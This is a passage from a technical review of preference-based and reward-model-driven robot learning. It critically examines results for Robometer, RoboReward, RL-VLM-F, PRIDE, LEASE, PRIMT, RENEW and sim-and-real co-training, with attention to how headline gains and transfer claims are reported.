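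The paper's headline figures mix absolute and relative gains. Its "32% relative improvement" in distinguishing better attempts from worse ones probably compares Robometer's τ of 0.66, as given in the text, with RoboReward's 0.50. The tables give Robometer's τ as 0.64, which would make the improvement 28%.

Tests of Robometer by other groups gave more mixed results. *RoboValue* (2026) kept the task goals the same but changed the robot or the environment. Robometer's scores correlated more strongly with time than RoboReward-4B's when the robot changed (86.8 against 79.2), but slightly less strongly when the environment changed (81.4 against 83.5). *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found Robometer almost perfect at recognising success in one group of tasks and noticeably weaker in two others. The paper suggests that Robometer did well on the first group because it had been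 trained on similar data.

### Training policies on Robometer's scores

Liang and colleagues also trained policies on the reward model's scores. In one experiment, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. The learning algorithm steered a frozen, pretrained VLA by choosing the random noise it generates actions from. The reward model scored the attempts and determined when the task was complete, and people only reset the scene.

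With Robometer, success rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of robot time, compared with 55% for RoboReward. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The paper summarises these results as a 2.5-fold advantage, which is the average of the two ratios, 1.5 and 3.5. Averaging the success rates first gives 77.5% for Robometer and 37.5% for RoboReward, a ratio of about 2.

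The difference came largely from false successes. In the bowl task, RoboReward recognised 6 real successes but also marked 45 failures as successes, often when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer recognised 18 successes and made no such mistakes.

The broader claim that success rates were "2.4–4.5×" higher is also relative. The 2.4 comes from offline reinforcement learning on a mixture of good and bad trajectories, with a robot absent from Robometer's training data. The 4.5 comes from using the scores to select training clips for imitation. The baselines' success rates were low there, so a modest absolute gain would have produced a large ratio.

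These experiments tested whether a reward model can transfer to new scenes and robots, but not whether the policies can, because each policy was trained and tested on the same task. The comparison put RoboReward at some disadvantage because Lee's group designed it to score complete attempts, while Liang's group queried it at every step.

In a test of failure detection on a real arm, Robometer caught 77% of failures but flagged 30% of successes as failures. It cannot sense contact forces, so it may miss a weak grip until the object slips. Its training data may lack rare kinds of failure, and a policy that exploits reward errors could find those failures.

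### How accurate general vision-language models are

RoboReward gives an attempt a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Most public robot data shows successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also added real robot attempts from RoboArena that people had scored.

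RoboReward tested 22 vision-language models, including two of its own, on 2,831 episodes that a person had checked. The episodes came from the same collections as RoboReward's training data, but their instructions did not appear in that data. The table shows the average error for some of the models, in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | All episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
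| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward-8B was trained | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

All the models made much larger errors on some robots and scenes than on others. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of household tasks and 1.37 on tabletop tasks with a PR2 robot. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error overall, but it was off by 1.39 points on average for a pair of robot arms handling towels. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate on any particular robot. The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may rank differently.

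GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because Lee's group used it to help write the altered instructions and to reject examples whose scores it marked as wrong. The people who checked the test set also saw its explanations. On RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

The value of the artificial failures is also uncertain. When the group trained RoboReward-4B without them, its error on all episodes rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. Lee and colleagues plausibly conclude that artificial failures cover many more robots and scenes. But the same procedure produced the test failures outside RoboArena, so part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with how the examples were made.

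### Does a more accurate reward produce a better policy?

Lee and colleagues trained policies in three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models' accuracy on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' success. This seems to conflict with experiments by Tien and colleagues, in which policies trained with reward models of high test accuracy often failed.

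The training method may explain the difference. Tien's group trained policies from scratch, and these found behaviour far outside the reward model's data. Lee's group steered a policy pretrained on demonstrations, which probably kept it closer to behaviour that the reward model could score accurately. The reward models in the correlation also ranged from untrained to fully trained, which makes a strong correlation more likely. The result is therefore better evidence that test scores can rule out poor reward models than that a good score guarantees success.

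In two tasks on a real robot arm, the group compared rewards from two models with rewards from a person. Neither task was in RoboReward's training data, and each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

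The order matches the two models' accuracy in the benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Gemini's mistakes included a score of 5 for a drawer that stayed closed, a 2 for one the robot had opened, and a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

### Asking a model to compare two images

A general vision-language model can also provide preference labels instead of scores. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, combined such labels with PEBBLE's training loop. The user only writes a description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The system then repeats these steps:

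1. The policy practises, and the system stores images of the scene.
2. The system picks two images at random and asks the vision-language model to describe them and explain any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt contains this answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The system discards pairs labelled −1 and trains a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each segment is a single image.

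The developers tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, including three from Meta-World and three with cloth, rope or water. It matched or exceeded training on scripted labels in six of them. Asking the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse than RL-VLM-F in every task. In the drawer task, most of these scores were 0, so the reward model learned to output 0 everywhere. Similarity between an image and the text, another common source of reward, solved only the easiest task. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes similarity scores as too coarse for manipulation.

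The model usually labelled pairs correctly when one image showed much more progress than the other, but with smaller differences it gave more wrong answers and more often gave no preference. As a result, the learned rewards were noisy, with many small dips along a perfect trajectory. In the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the reward did not peak when the task was most complete. Gemini-Pro also did poorly on cloth folding, so the group used GPT-4V for that task.

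The set-up made the comparisons easier than they would be on a real robot. In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images, moved the camera to show the object clearly and started the gripper close to it. A single image cannot show whether a movement was fast, smooth or safe. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a later version that applied the same labelling to stored data from real robots.

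Liang and colleagues tested this kind of labelling in their six unseen scenes, using GPT-5 mini and only the final image of each attempt. The labels were correct for 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. For pairs showing different tasks, the figures were 65.1% and 97.6%. They left the robot visible and seem to have used a single prompt, so the test was harder than the original experiments. Answers of "no difference" may also have counted as errors, although RL-VLM-F would have discarded them. Even so, good results in a tidy simulator evidently do not guarantee accurate labels elsewhere. PrefO2O used RL-VLM-F as a baseline, and inaccurate labels may partly explain its weaker performance there.

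### Scripted labels and human labels

Scripted teachers also label preferences automatically, but they use the true reward and never misjudge an image. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared scripted teachers with a crowd of people in training a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Either a scripted teacher or the crowd supplied 100 labels in each of ten rounds, spaced 20,000 steps apart. Fifty people in the crowd judged each pair, and their most common answer became the label. The last round came at 190,000 steps, and training continued without new labels to 500,000 steps.

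The table shows each agent's true reward as a fraction of what soft actor-critic earned when it trained on the true reward.

| Task | Crowd, up to 190,000 steps | Scripted, up to 190,000 steps | Crowd, afterwards | Scripted, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on scripted labels did about equally well while labels were still arriving. After that, the agents trained on scripted labels did better, most clearly at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal.

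Their other measurements only partly support this. People agreed with one another more as training went on, and their agreement with the scripted teacher fell in the last two rounds only for walking. For standing and running, it rose slightly. Alternatively, the crowd may have consistently preferred something different from the benchmark's reward. The agent trained to walk from the crowd's labels ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground, and the crowd may have been satisfied with that.

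The comparison was cleaner in the first round, because the crowd and the scripted teacher labelled the same pairs. They gave the same label for 71% of pairs in standing, 75% in walking and 58% in running. Yet agents trained on the crowd's labels did better than those trained on the scripted teacher's labels on all three tasks, for example 0.87 against 0.69 in walking. Most behaviour at this stage was almost random. The crowd often declared a tie, while the scripted teacher always chose a winner, even when the difference in reward was tiny. Ties may have kept the reward model from learning meaningless distinctions.

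Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most, rather than a random selection, lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.56 in walking and from 0.66 to 0.55 in standing, and made little difference in running.

These results come from three tasks with one simulated body, so they may not hold for manipulation. Human and scripted labels can also differ greatly, as they did for pen-turning in the 2026 experiments with FB-PbRL. Experiments using only scripted labels would not have shown this disagreement.

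### What this means for benchmark results

A scripted teacher gives a method an advantage that a person would not, because the same reward function generates the labels and scores the final performance. A high score therefore shows that the method recovered the benchmark's reward, not that a person would be happy with the behaviour. The benchmark's reward can also be a poor guide to the task. RL-VLM-F did better than scripted labels at sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect the reason is that the hand-written reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

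Most efficiency results for preference methods, including PEBBLE's and STAR's, come mainly from tests with scripted labels. They are reasonable evidence of which method learns faster from consistent answers, particularly early in training, but weaker evidence of how good an agent will eventually become with a human teacher or how many labels a person would have to give. PEARL's label accuracy likewise measures agreement with the benchmark's reward, and people might agree with the copied labels more often or less often than this accuracy suggests.

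Flipping a fixed share of labels at random, as one of the B-Pref teachers does, only partly solves the problem. Vision-language models make more mistakes when two images are similar, and people may consistently want something that the written reward omits. Both kinds of error are systematic, so collecting more labels would not average them out. Researchers can also miss the problem in a human study if they end it too early. In the experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, stopping at 190,000 steps would have made the two kinds of labels look interchangeable.

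## Adding generated experience to preference training

Machines can generate the experience used in preference training as well as the labels. A robot gathers experience slowly, but a generative model trained on the robot's replay buffer can produce another 100,000 steps in about 90 seconds. Several groups have used generated experience to reduce the amount of practice or the number of labels an agent needs. They have barely tested whether it also prepares the agent for new tasks or states.

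### How a diffusion model produces transitions

A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for a single step. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, trained a diffusion model to produce whole transitions. They turned each transition into a list of numbers (42 for a simulated two-legged walker) and rescaled the numbers to a common range.

During training, the method adds random noise ε of strength σ to a recorded transition x, and a network D, the denoiser, learns to recover the original:

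$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|D(x+\varepsilon;\sigma) - x\big\|^2$$

Under heavy noise, almost any recorded transition could be the original, so the best guess is close to the average of them all. The guess becomes more specific as the noise decreases, because only a few similar transitions still fit.

To generate a transition, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in 128 steps. In its basic form, each step shrinks the distance between the current list and the denoiser's guess:

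$$x_{\text{new}} = D(x;\sigma) + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma}\,\big(x - D(x;\sigma)\big)$$

Suppose the number for the gripper's height is 5, the denoiser's guess is 3 and the noise level falls from 2 to 1.5. The new number is 3 + (1.5 / 2) × (5 − 3) = 4.5. The sampler that Lu and colleagues used also adds a little fresh noise during sampling. Once the noise is gone, the list is a complete transition.

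The network denoises all the numbers together, so the next state and reward should fit the state and action. Lu and colleagues checked this against the simulator, using a model trained on 15% of one walker dataset. The generated transitions were generally further from the recorded data than copies of that data with random noise added, but their next states and rewards were much more accurate.

In offline tests, replacing whole datasets with 5 million generated transitions changed the average scores of three algorithms on locomotion tasks by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Generated data helped more when real data was scarce. Trained on only 3% of a large walker dataset, the diffusion model produced enough useful data for agents to come close to their original performance.

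Lu and colleagues also tested agents that were still collecting experience. After every 10,000 real steps, they retrained the diffusion model and generated a million transitions. Soft actor-critic drew half of its training data from these transitions and made 20 updates per real step instead of the usual one. Earlier research had found that 20 updates per step make soft actor-critic worse on average, because it overfits and overestimates values. With the generated data, soft actor-critic matched or beat REDQ on most of the six tasks. REDQ copes with 20 updates per step by training ten critics. The generated data therefore seems to work partly by reducing overfitting. The agents were trained and tested on the same tasks, so the gain was in sample efficiency.

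### PRIDE

Feng and colleagues combined this kind of generator with PEBBLE. Their method, PRIDE, works as follows:

1. The policy explores using PEBBLE's reward for variety.
2. At regular intervals, the teacher compares pairs of segments from the real replay buffer, and the reward model trains on the labels.
3. The program recomputes the rewards in the real buffer.
4. At separate intervals, the diffusion model trains on the real buffer and adds a large batch of generated transitions to a second buffer.
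5. Soft actor-critic trains on a fixed mix of real and generated transitions.

The teacher never judges generated transitions, because the diffusion model produces isolated steps that don't join into segments the teacher could compare. These transitions therefore add no information about preferences. Any reduction in the number of labels needed has to come from a policy that makes better use of the reward model, or from better behaviour that gives the teacher more informative pairs.

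Feng and colleagues compared PRIDE with PEBBLE on three locomotion and four manipulation tasks. They used a scripted teacher, five runs per task and the same number of labels for both methods.

| Task | PRIDE compared with PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Quadruped walking (2,000 labels) | Learned faster and ended higher |
| Two-legged walking (1,000 labels) | Learned faster and ended higher |
| Cheetah running (1,000 labels) | Learned faster, ended level |
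| Pressing a button | Learned much faster |
| Opening a door | Higher success, close to 100%, with less variation between runs |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | Similar, with large variation between runs |
| Opening a drawer | Similar, with large variation between runs |

PRIDE also matched or outperformed PEBBLE on four tasks with at most half as many labels, and in cheetah running it reached a similar final score with a quarter as many. PEBBLE was the only baseline, so the experiments don't show whether a method that takes less compute could have reduced the number of labels as much.

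In quadruped walking, PRIDE did best when half of each training batch was generated. It learned slowly and ended with a poor score when the share was 30% or 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest that 30% adds too little variety and that 100% leads the agent to overfit to generated data, some of which is unrealistic. The explanation for 30% is incomplete, because too little variety should make PRIDE behave much like PEBBLE, which uses no generated data. Plotting PEBBLE alongside the three mixes would show whether a small share of generated data hurts performance.

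Despite the paper's claim of better generalisation, every agent trained and tested on the same task.

### What a generator fitted to the buffer can add

A perfect diffusion model would reproduce the distribution of transitions in the buffer, so training on its output would be much like replaying the buffer. Generated data adds something only where the network fills gaps between recorded transitions. If the buffer contains transitions with the carrot 10 cm and 12 cm from the plate, the model may produce a plausible one at 11 cm. Training on these transitions can make the critic smoother and less prone to memorising individual steps.

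The model has no such basis for carrots at the edge of the table if the robot has never encountered one there. It also can't predict how a heavier carrot would slide, or which behaviour the teacher would prefer in a new task. Its samples tend to keep the buffer's proportions, so the coverage ratio changes little. Corrado and Hanna moved the goal in recorded experience knowing that this would leave the physics intact, whereas the model is not given information about which changes do so.

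Lu and colleagues' tests with a four-legged robot in mazes illustrate the limits of generated data. In the smallest maze, generated data raised the average score from 70.8 to 88.9. In the medium maze, the score was 0.3 with the original data and 0.5 with generated data, and in the large maze it was 0 with either. The algorithm could not learn the larger mazes from the original data, and more data of the same kind did not help.

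Generated experience can still widen coverage indirectly. If it helps the policy improve sooner, the policy also reaches new parts of the task sooner and adds real experience from them to the buffer. This works only for states that the robot can reach during training, so it would not help with an object or a robot body held out for the test.

### Keeping generated rewards current

Each generated transition includes a reward. The environment's reward function never changed in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, but PRIDE's reward model changes whenever new labels arrive. The published algorithm then recomputes rewards only in the real buffer. The diffusion model learns the new rewards the next time it trains on that buffer, but transitions it generated earlier keep their old rewards.

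For example, suppose an early reward model gives a reward of 1 for waving the arm above the table, and later labels lower this to −0.5. If half of the training data is generated and all its examples of waving carry the old reward, the average reward for waving is 0.25, so the critic still learns that waving is worthwhile.

The size of the problem depends on how often the diffusion model retrains and how long old transitions stay in the second buffer. Lu and colleagues suggest limiting the size of that buffer to keep out stale data. If it held only the latest batch, no generated reward could be older than one retraining interval. The problem should also fade once the last labels are collected and the reward model stops changing.

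Outdated rewards could matter, since relabelling was an important part of PEBBLE's success on the quadruped. They might also help explain why PRIDE did badly on generated data alone, when offline agents with fixed rewards had done well on it. However, PRIDE beat PEBBLE on the quadruped, so any harm from outdated rewards did not outweigh the benefit of generated data there.

The simplest remedy is to apply the current reward model to the generated transitions too, since it needs only the state and the action. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates generation from reward assignment. A diffusion model generates trajectories, and a separate network, trained on recorded rewards rather than preferences, assigns their rewards. A filter then removes trajectories that fit the target physics badly or have low expected returns.

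*FaST* (2026) describes a generator that produces the state, action, next state and reward in separate stages. This design would make it easy to replace the reward stage with the latest reward model. On twelve locomotion and maze benchmarks, agents trained on the generator's transitions matched those trained with Synthetic Experience Replay, and the generator produced transitions more than 90 times faster.

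### Learned dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a whole segment, which a teacher can compare with another segment. But errors accumulate from step to step, whereas a diffusion model like PRIDE's generates each transition independently.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, found that a dynamics model greatly reduced the number of real interactions a robot needed. The model could also produce varied pairs for the teacher to compare without moving the robot, and the reward model could start learning from imperfect demonstrations without any interaction. These results show gains in efficiency and safety but do not establish transfer to a held-out task.

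Learning about dynamics can help without generating any data. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to represent each state and action so that the representation captures what happens next, and built the reward model on it. On quadruped walking, two-legged walking and cheetah running, 50 labels matched the performance of existing methods with 500. PRIDE used the same three tasks but different label budgets, so the savings are not directly comparable. Still, a tenfold reduction without generated experience would be a demanding baseline for PRIDE. This result, too, concerns how quickly agents learn their training tasks.

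### LEASE: generated pairs with machine labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, used dynamics models to give the reward model more comparisons. Their method works offline, from stored trajectories without rewards and only 100 preference labels:

1. Seven dynamics models train on the stored trajectories, and the best five go on to the next stage. Three reward models train on the 100 labels.
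2. The current policy acts inside the dynamics models, which produces pairs of trajectories.
3. The reward models label each pair, and a filter removes the doubtful ones.
4. The reward models train again on the original and the new pairs.
5. An offline algorithm trains the policy on the stored trajectories, using the learned rewards.

The generated trajectories thus train the reward model, whereas PRIDE's generated transitions train the policy.

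The filter keeps a pair if the reward models assign the chosen label a high average probability and their predictions vary little. For locomotion, the average must exceed 0.85 and the standard deviation must be below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the offline algorithm. A pair passes if the three models give probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 that trajectory A is preferred. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, the filter removes the pair because the standard deviation is about 0.09, even though the average is 0.92.

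Liu and colleagues derived a bound that explains why the quality of the labels matters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \eta\,\Omega + \text{complexity} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here η is an upper limit on the share of wrong machine labels, Ω is the largest possible loss on a pair, and the complexity term measures how flexible the reward model is. N<sub>l</sub> and N<sub>u</sub> are the numbers of original and generated pairs. For δ = 0.05, raising the total from 100 pairs to 10,000 shrinks the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. But if 13% of the machine labels are wrong and Ω is 2, the label-error term stays at 0.26 however many pairs are generated. This generalization bound applies to new pairs from the same source as the training pairs, not to new tasks.

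The experiments covered three locomotion tasks labelled by people and three simulated-hand tasks labelled by a script. CQL and IQL are offline algorithms that use different methods to guard against overestimating values. The scores are averages on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus generated pairs |
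|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Generated pairs raised the average in every row, but the evidence that they can replace 1,900 labels is mixed. In locomotion with IQL, they closed less than a tenth of the gap. With CQL, they closed nearly all of it, but about 70% of that gain came from one walker dataset, where the standard deviation over three runs was 18 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results on some expert data to its narrow range, which also limits the range of the generated trajectories. A dynamics model fitted to narrow data therefore has much the same weakness as PRIDE's diffusion model.

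The benchmark may also be too easy to test a method meant to reduce the number of labels needed. Cutting the labels from 100 to 20 lowered LEASE's average by only 0.8 points in locomotion with CQL and 2.7 points on the hand tasks with IQL. Liu and colleagues attribute these small drops to the benchmark's simple rewards.

Filtering raised the accuracy of the machine labels from 85.4% to 87.4% on three hand datasets and raised the locomotion policies' scores by 5.6% on average. On two locomotion datasets, a reward model trained on unfiltered pairs was less accurate than one trained on the 100 labels alone.

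The filter cannot detect an error that all the reward models share, as could happen in the earlier toy case. Their predictions would then agree with high confidence, and LEASE would add the wrong labels to the training data. The experiments scored agents only on the tasks that their stored trajectories came from, so they did not test how often such errors occur on unfamiliar tasks.

### PRIMT: trajectories written by a language model

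A generator can add information that isn't in the buffer if it has learned from other data. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, which has learned from a vast amount of text and images, to write robot trajectories. GPT-4o also supplied the preference labels by judging both the recorded numbers and selected images from each trajectory.

Before training starts, the language model plans the task and turns the plan into a program. Running the program with different starting positions and settings, such as the height from which the gripper approaches, produces 200 trajectories. Wang and colleagues don't assume that these trajectories are good. Some of those for pressing a button miss it, but they still approach the button, so comparing one with random movement gives a clear preference.

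During training, the language model also makes small edits to preferred trajectories. If a robot places a cube successfully, for instance, the edited version might hesitate before grasping it. The language model checks that the edit has made the trajectory worse. An extra loss then teaches the reward model which step made the difference:

$$L = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{edited}} \log\!\big(1+e^{\,r(s'_t)-r(s_t)}\big) \;+ \sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{edited}} \big(r(s_t)-r(s'_t)\big)^2$$

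In this formula, s<sub>t</sub> is a state in the preferred trajectory and s′<sub>t</sub> is the corresponding state in the edited one. If the edited step has a reward of 0.2 and the original 0.6, the loss for that step is 0.51. With the rewards reversed, it is 0.91. The second sum keeps the rewards equal wherever the trajectories are the same.

The edited trajectories can be physically inconsistent, because PRIMT changes only some steps and lightly smooths a few neighbouring ones. If an edit makes the gripper close too late to catch a carrot, the later steps may still show the carrot rising with the arm. This probably does little harm to a reward model that scores each state separately. It would be a bigger problem for a policy or a dynamics model, but PRIMT uses the edits only to train the reward model.

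On two locomotion and six manipulation tasks, with five runs each, PRIMT consistently did better than other methods that get their labels from language or vision-language models. It was competitive with PEBBLE trained on scripted labels and beat it at sweeping an object into a hole and inserting a peg. These results do not show that PRIMT's labels were better than the scripted ones, because its agents also learned from written and edited trajectories, which the PEBBLE agents did not have.

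Wang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on two manipulation tasks. Without the starting trajectories, agents learned more slowly at first but reached similar final performance, so the trajectories mainly improved sample efficiency. Without the edits, or with the edits but not the extra loss, final performance was much lower.

The researchers trained and tested PRIMT on the same eight tasks. One task involves picking up randomly chosen household objects, but they did not hold any objects out for testing. They did test transfer from simulation to reality by running policies trained in simulation on a real Kinova arm, where PRIMT lifted and stacked blocks better than PrefCLM, an earlier method based on language models. The synthetic trajectories' contribution to this transfer is unknown, because PRIMT also gets its labels differently from PrefCLM and no real-robot test left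 the trajectories out.

### RENEW: using preferences to repair the generator

An agent that practises inside a learned model can exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the policy learns to take that route and then fails in the real maze. The usual defence is to keep the policy away from states where the model is uncertain, but this also keeps it from practising there. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses preferences to correct the model itself.

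The teacher chooses the more realistic of two predicted transitions, regardless of which is better for the task. This matters because a teacher who judges success might prefer the shortcut through the wall. The model's own probabilities take the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. For two single steps A and B, to which the model gives probabilities T(A) and T(B), the formula becomes

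$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{T(A)}{T(A)+T(B)}$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers stopping is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. When the teacher chooses stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

Learning a model entirely this way is inefficient. In small grid worlds, a model needed about a million labels to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a pretrained model and collects labels mainly for states where the predictions of three versions of the model differ. The table shows the percentage of correctly predicted transitions in mazes after 1,600 labels.

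| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels about random states made the pretrained model worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW improved it.

These results suggest that preferences can add information about physics that the recorded data lacks, which neither PRIDE nor LEASE attempts. The evidence is still far from robotics, because a program with access to the true transitions gave the labels and the environments were small grids and simple control problems. The accuracy figures probably include transitions missing from the pretraining data, which is a limited held-out test of the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not train a policy in the repaired model, so it is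 unknown whether an agent would exploit it less or cope better with new states.

### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test of PRIDE could use a simulated arm that pushes a block to a target. During training, all targets would lie in the left half of the table, and the teacher would compare only behaviour from that half. The test would use targets in the right half, at several distances from the boundary. The experiment would compare five kinds of agent:

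- PEBBLE with the same number of labels, real steps and updates as PRIDE
- PEBBLE with extra real experience from the left half
- PRIDE as published
- PRIDE with up-to-date rewards on its generated transitions
- PEBBLE with recorded experience edited so that some targets lie in the right half

The edited experience would show how much it can help to widen coverage. Running every version with both the true reward and a learned one would separate policy failures from reward model failures.

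PRIDE learns faster, so it could seem to transfer better after equal training time only because it mastered the task sooner. The researchers should therefore also compare saved policies that succeed equally often on the left. They would also need more than the usual five runs. If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 13 points with five runs each and 6 with twenty.

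Finally, they should count the generated transitions with targets in the right half and check them against the simulator. A diffusion model trained on the left half should produce few of them, mostly near the boundary, so any benefit from filling gaps should fade with distance from the boundary. If PRIDE also did better far from the boundary, where it had generated no transitions, the likely explanation would be that the generated data reduced overfitting. That would be real transfer, but it would come from a smoother policy or critic instead of wider coverage.

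## What simulated and generated data do for transfer in manipulation and locomotion

The experiments with generated data in preference training barely tested transfer. Robot learning without preference labels provides more evidence, because researchers there more often test on held-out objects, scenes or whole tasks. Most of the policies below imitate demonstrations, and a few learn from a reward that is not based on preferences. This evidence is relevant to how a preference-trained policy performs in new states, but it is indirect, because a reward model learned from comparisons can fail in ways these experiments would not detect.

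### Machine demonstrations alongside human ones

In *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared human demonstrations with demonstrations by reinforcement-learning agents on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. For each task, they trained a small diffusion policy to imitate a few human demonstrations, improved it through trial and error with PPO, and recorded 50 runs of the resulting agent that looked successful. The human data also had 50 demonstrations per task. They then trained the vision-language-action model π₀ on 90 of the tasks and tested it on 30 others.

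| Training data | The 90 training tasks | Unseen long tasks | Unseen goals | Unseen objects | Average of unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.47% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 2.06% |
| Both | – | 4.6% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.20% |

Replacing the human data with machine data raised success by 12 percentage points on the training tasks but by less than one point on the unseen tasks, so judging by the training tasks alone would greatly overstate the benefit. Combining the two sources more than doubled the success rate of either one alone on unseen tasks, but the policy still failed 95% of the time.

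Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to complementary strengths. The agents moved smoothly and almost identically each time, while people hesitated and used different strategies. The arm was idle at 3,007 moments in 4,500 human trajectories, and never in the agents' trajectories. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not give the size of the combined set, which may also have been twice as large. Training on 100 human demonstrations per task would have shown how much of the gain came from quantity alone.

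### Co-training on simulated and real demonstrations

Success in a simulator does not guarantee success on a real robot, because the images and the physics differ. One remedy is co-training, which mixes simulated and real demonstrations. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}$$

Each L on the right is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions in one dataset. In practice, α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data. *HyperSim* (2026) notes that setting α = 1 means training in simulation alone.

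The group tested three kitchen tasks on a Franka arm, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and three tabletop tasks on a humanoid, with 20 per task. Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", which have the same robot, goal and categories of object as the real task but different individual objects and scenery. The rest came from older simulations of other kitchen tasks. A program called MimicGen turned a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands by cutting each into segments, shifting the segments to fit new object positions and rejoining them.

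Average success on the real robots was 45.3% with real data alone, 76.8% with the older simulations added, 81.1% with the digital cousins added and 83.2% with both. The paper's headline improvement of 38% is therefore in percentage points, and the relative gain is 84%. A large part of the improvement came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average rises from 52.4% to 79.8%.

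These results concern the tasks and objects in the real demonstrations. The group also tested unseen objects and positions on one task per robot.

| Test | Real data only | Real data and digital cousins |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, familiar setting | 44% | 67% |
| Arm, unseen objects | 33% | 50% |
| Arm, unseen positions | 11% | 28% |
| Humanoid, familiar setting | 65% | 95% |
| Humanoid, unseen objects | 10% | 80% |
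| Humanoid, unseen positions | 43% | 100% |

Co-training with simulated data improved the arm's performance on both familiar and unseen objects, but the relative drop between them stayed at 25%. For the humanoid, co-training also cut the relative drop from 85% to 16%, making the policy much less sensitive to the change. The humanoid's real demonstrations all used the same red cup, while the simulator supplied cups of many shapes and colours. The arm's real demonstrations already covered nine categories of object. Simulated variety may therefore help most when the real data varies little.

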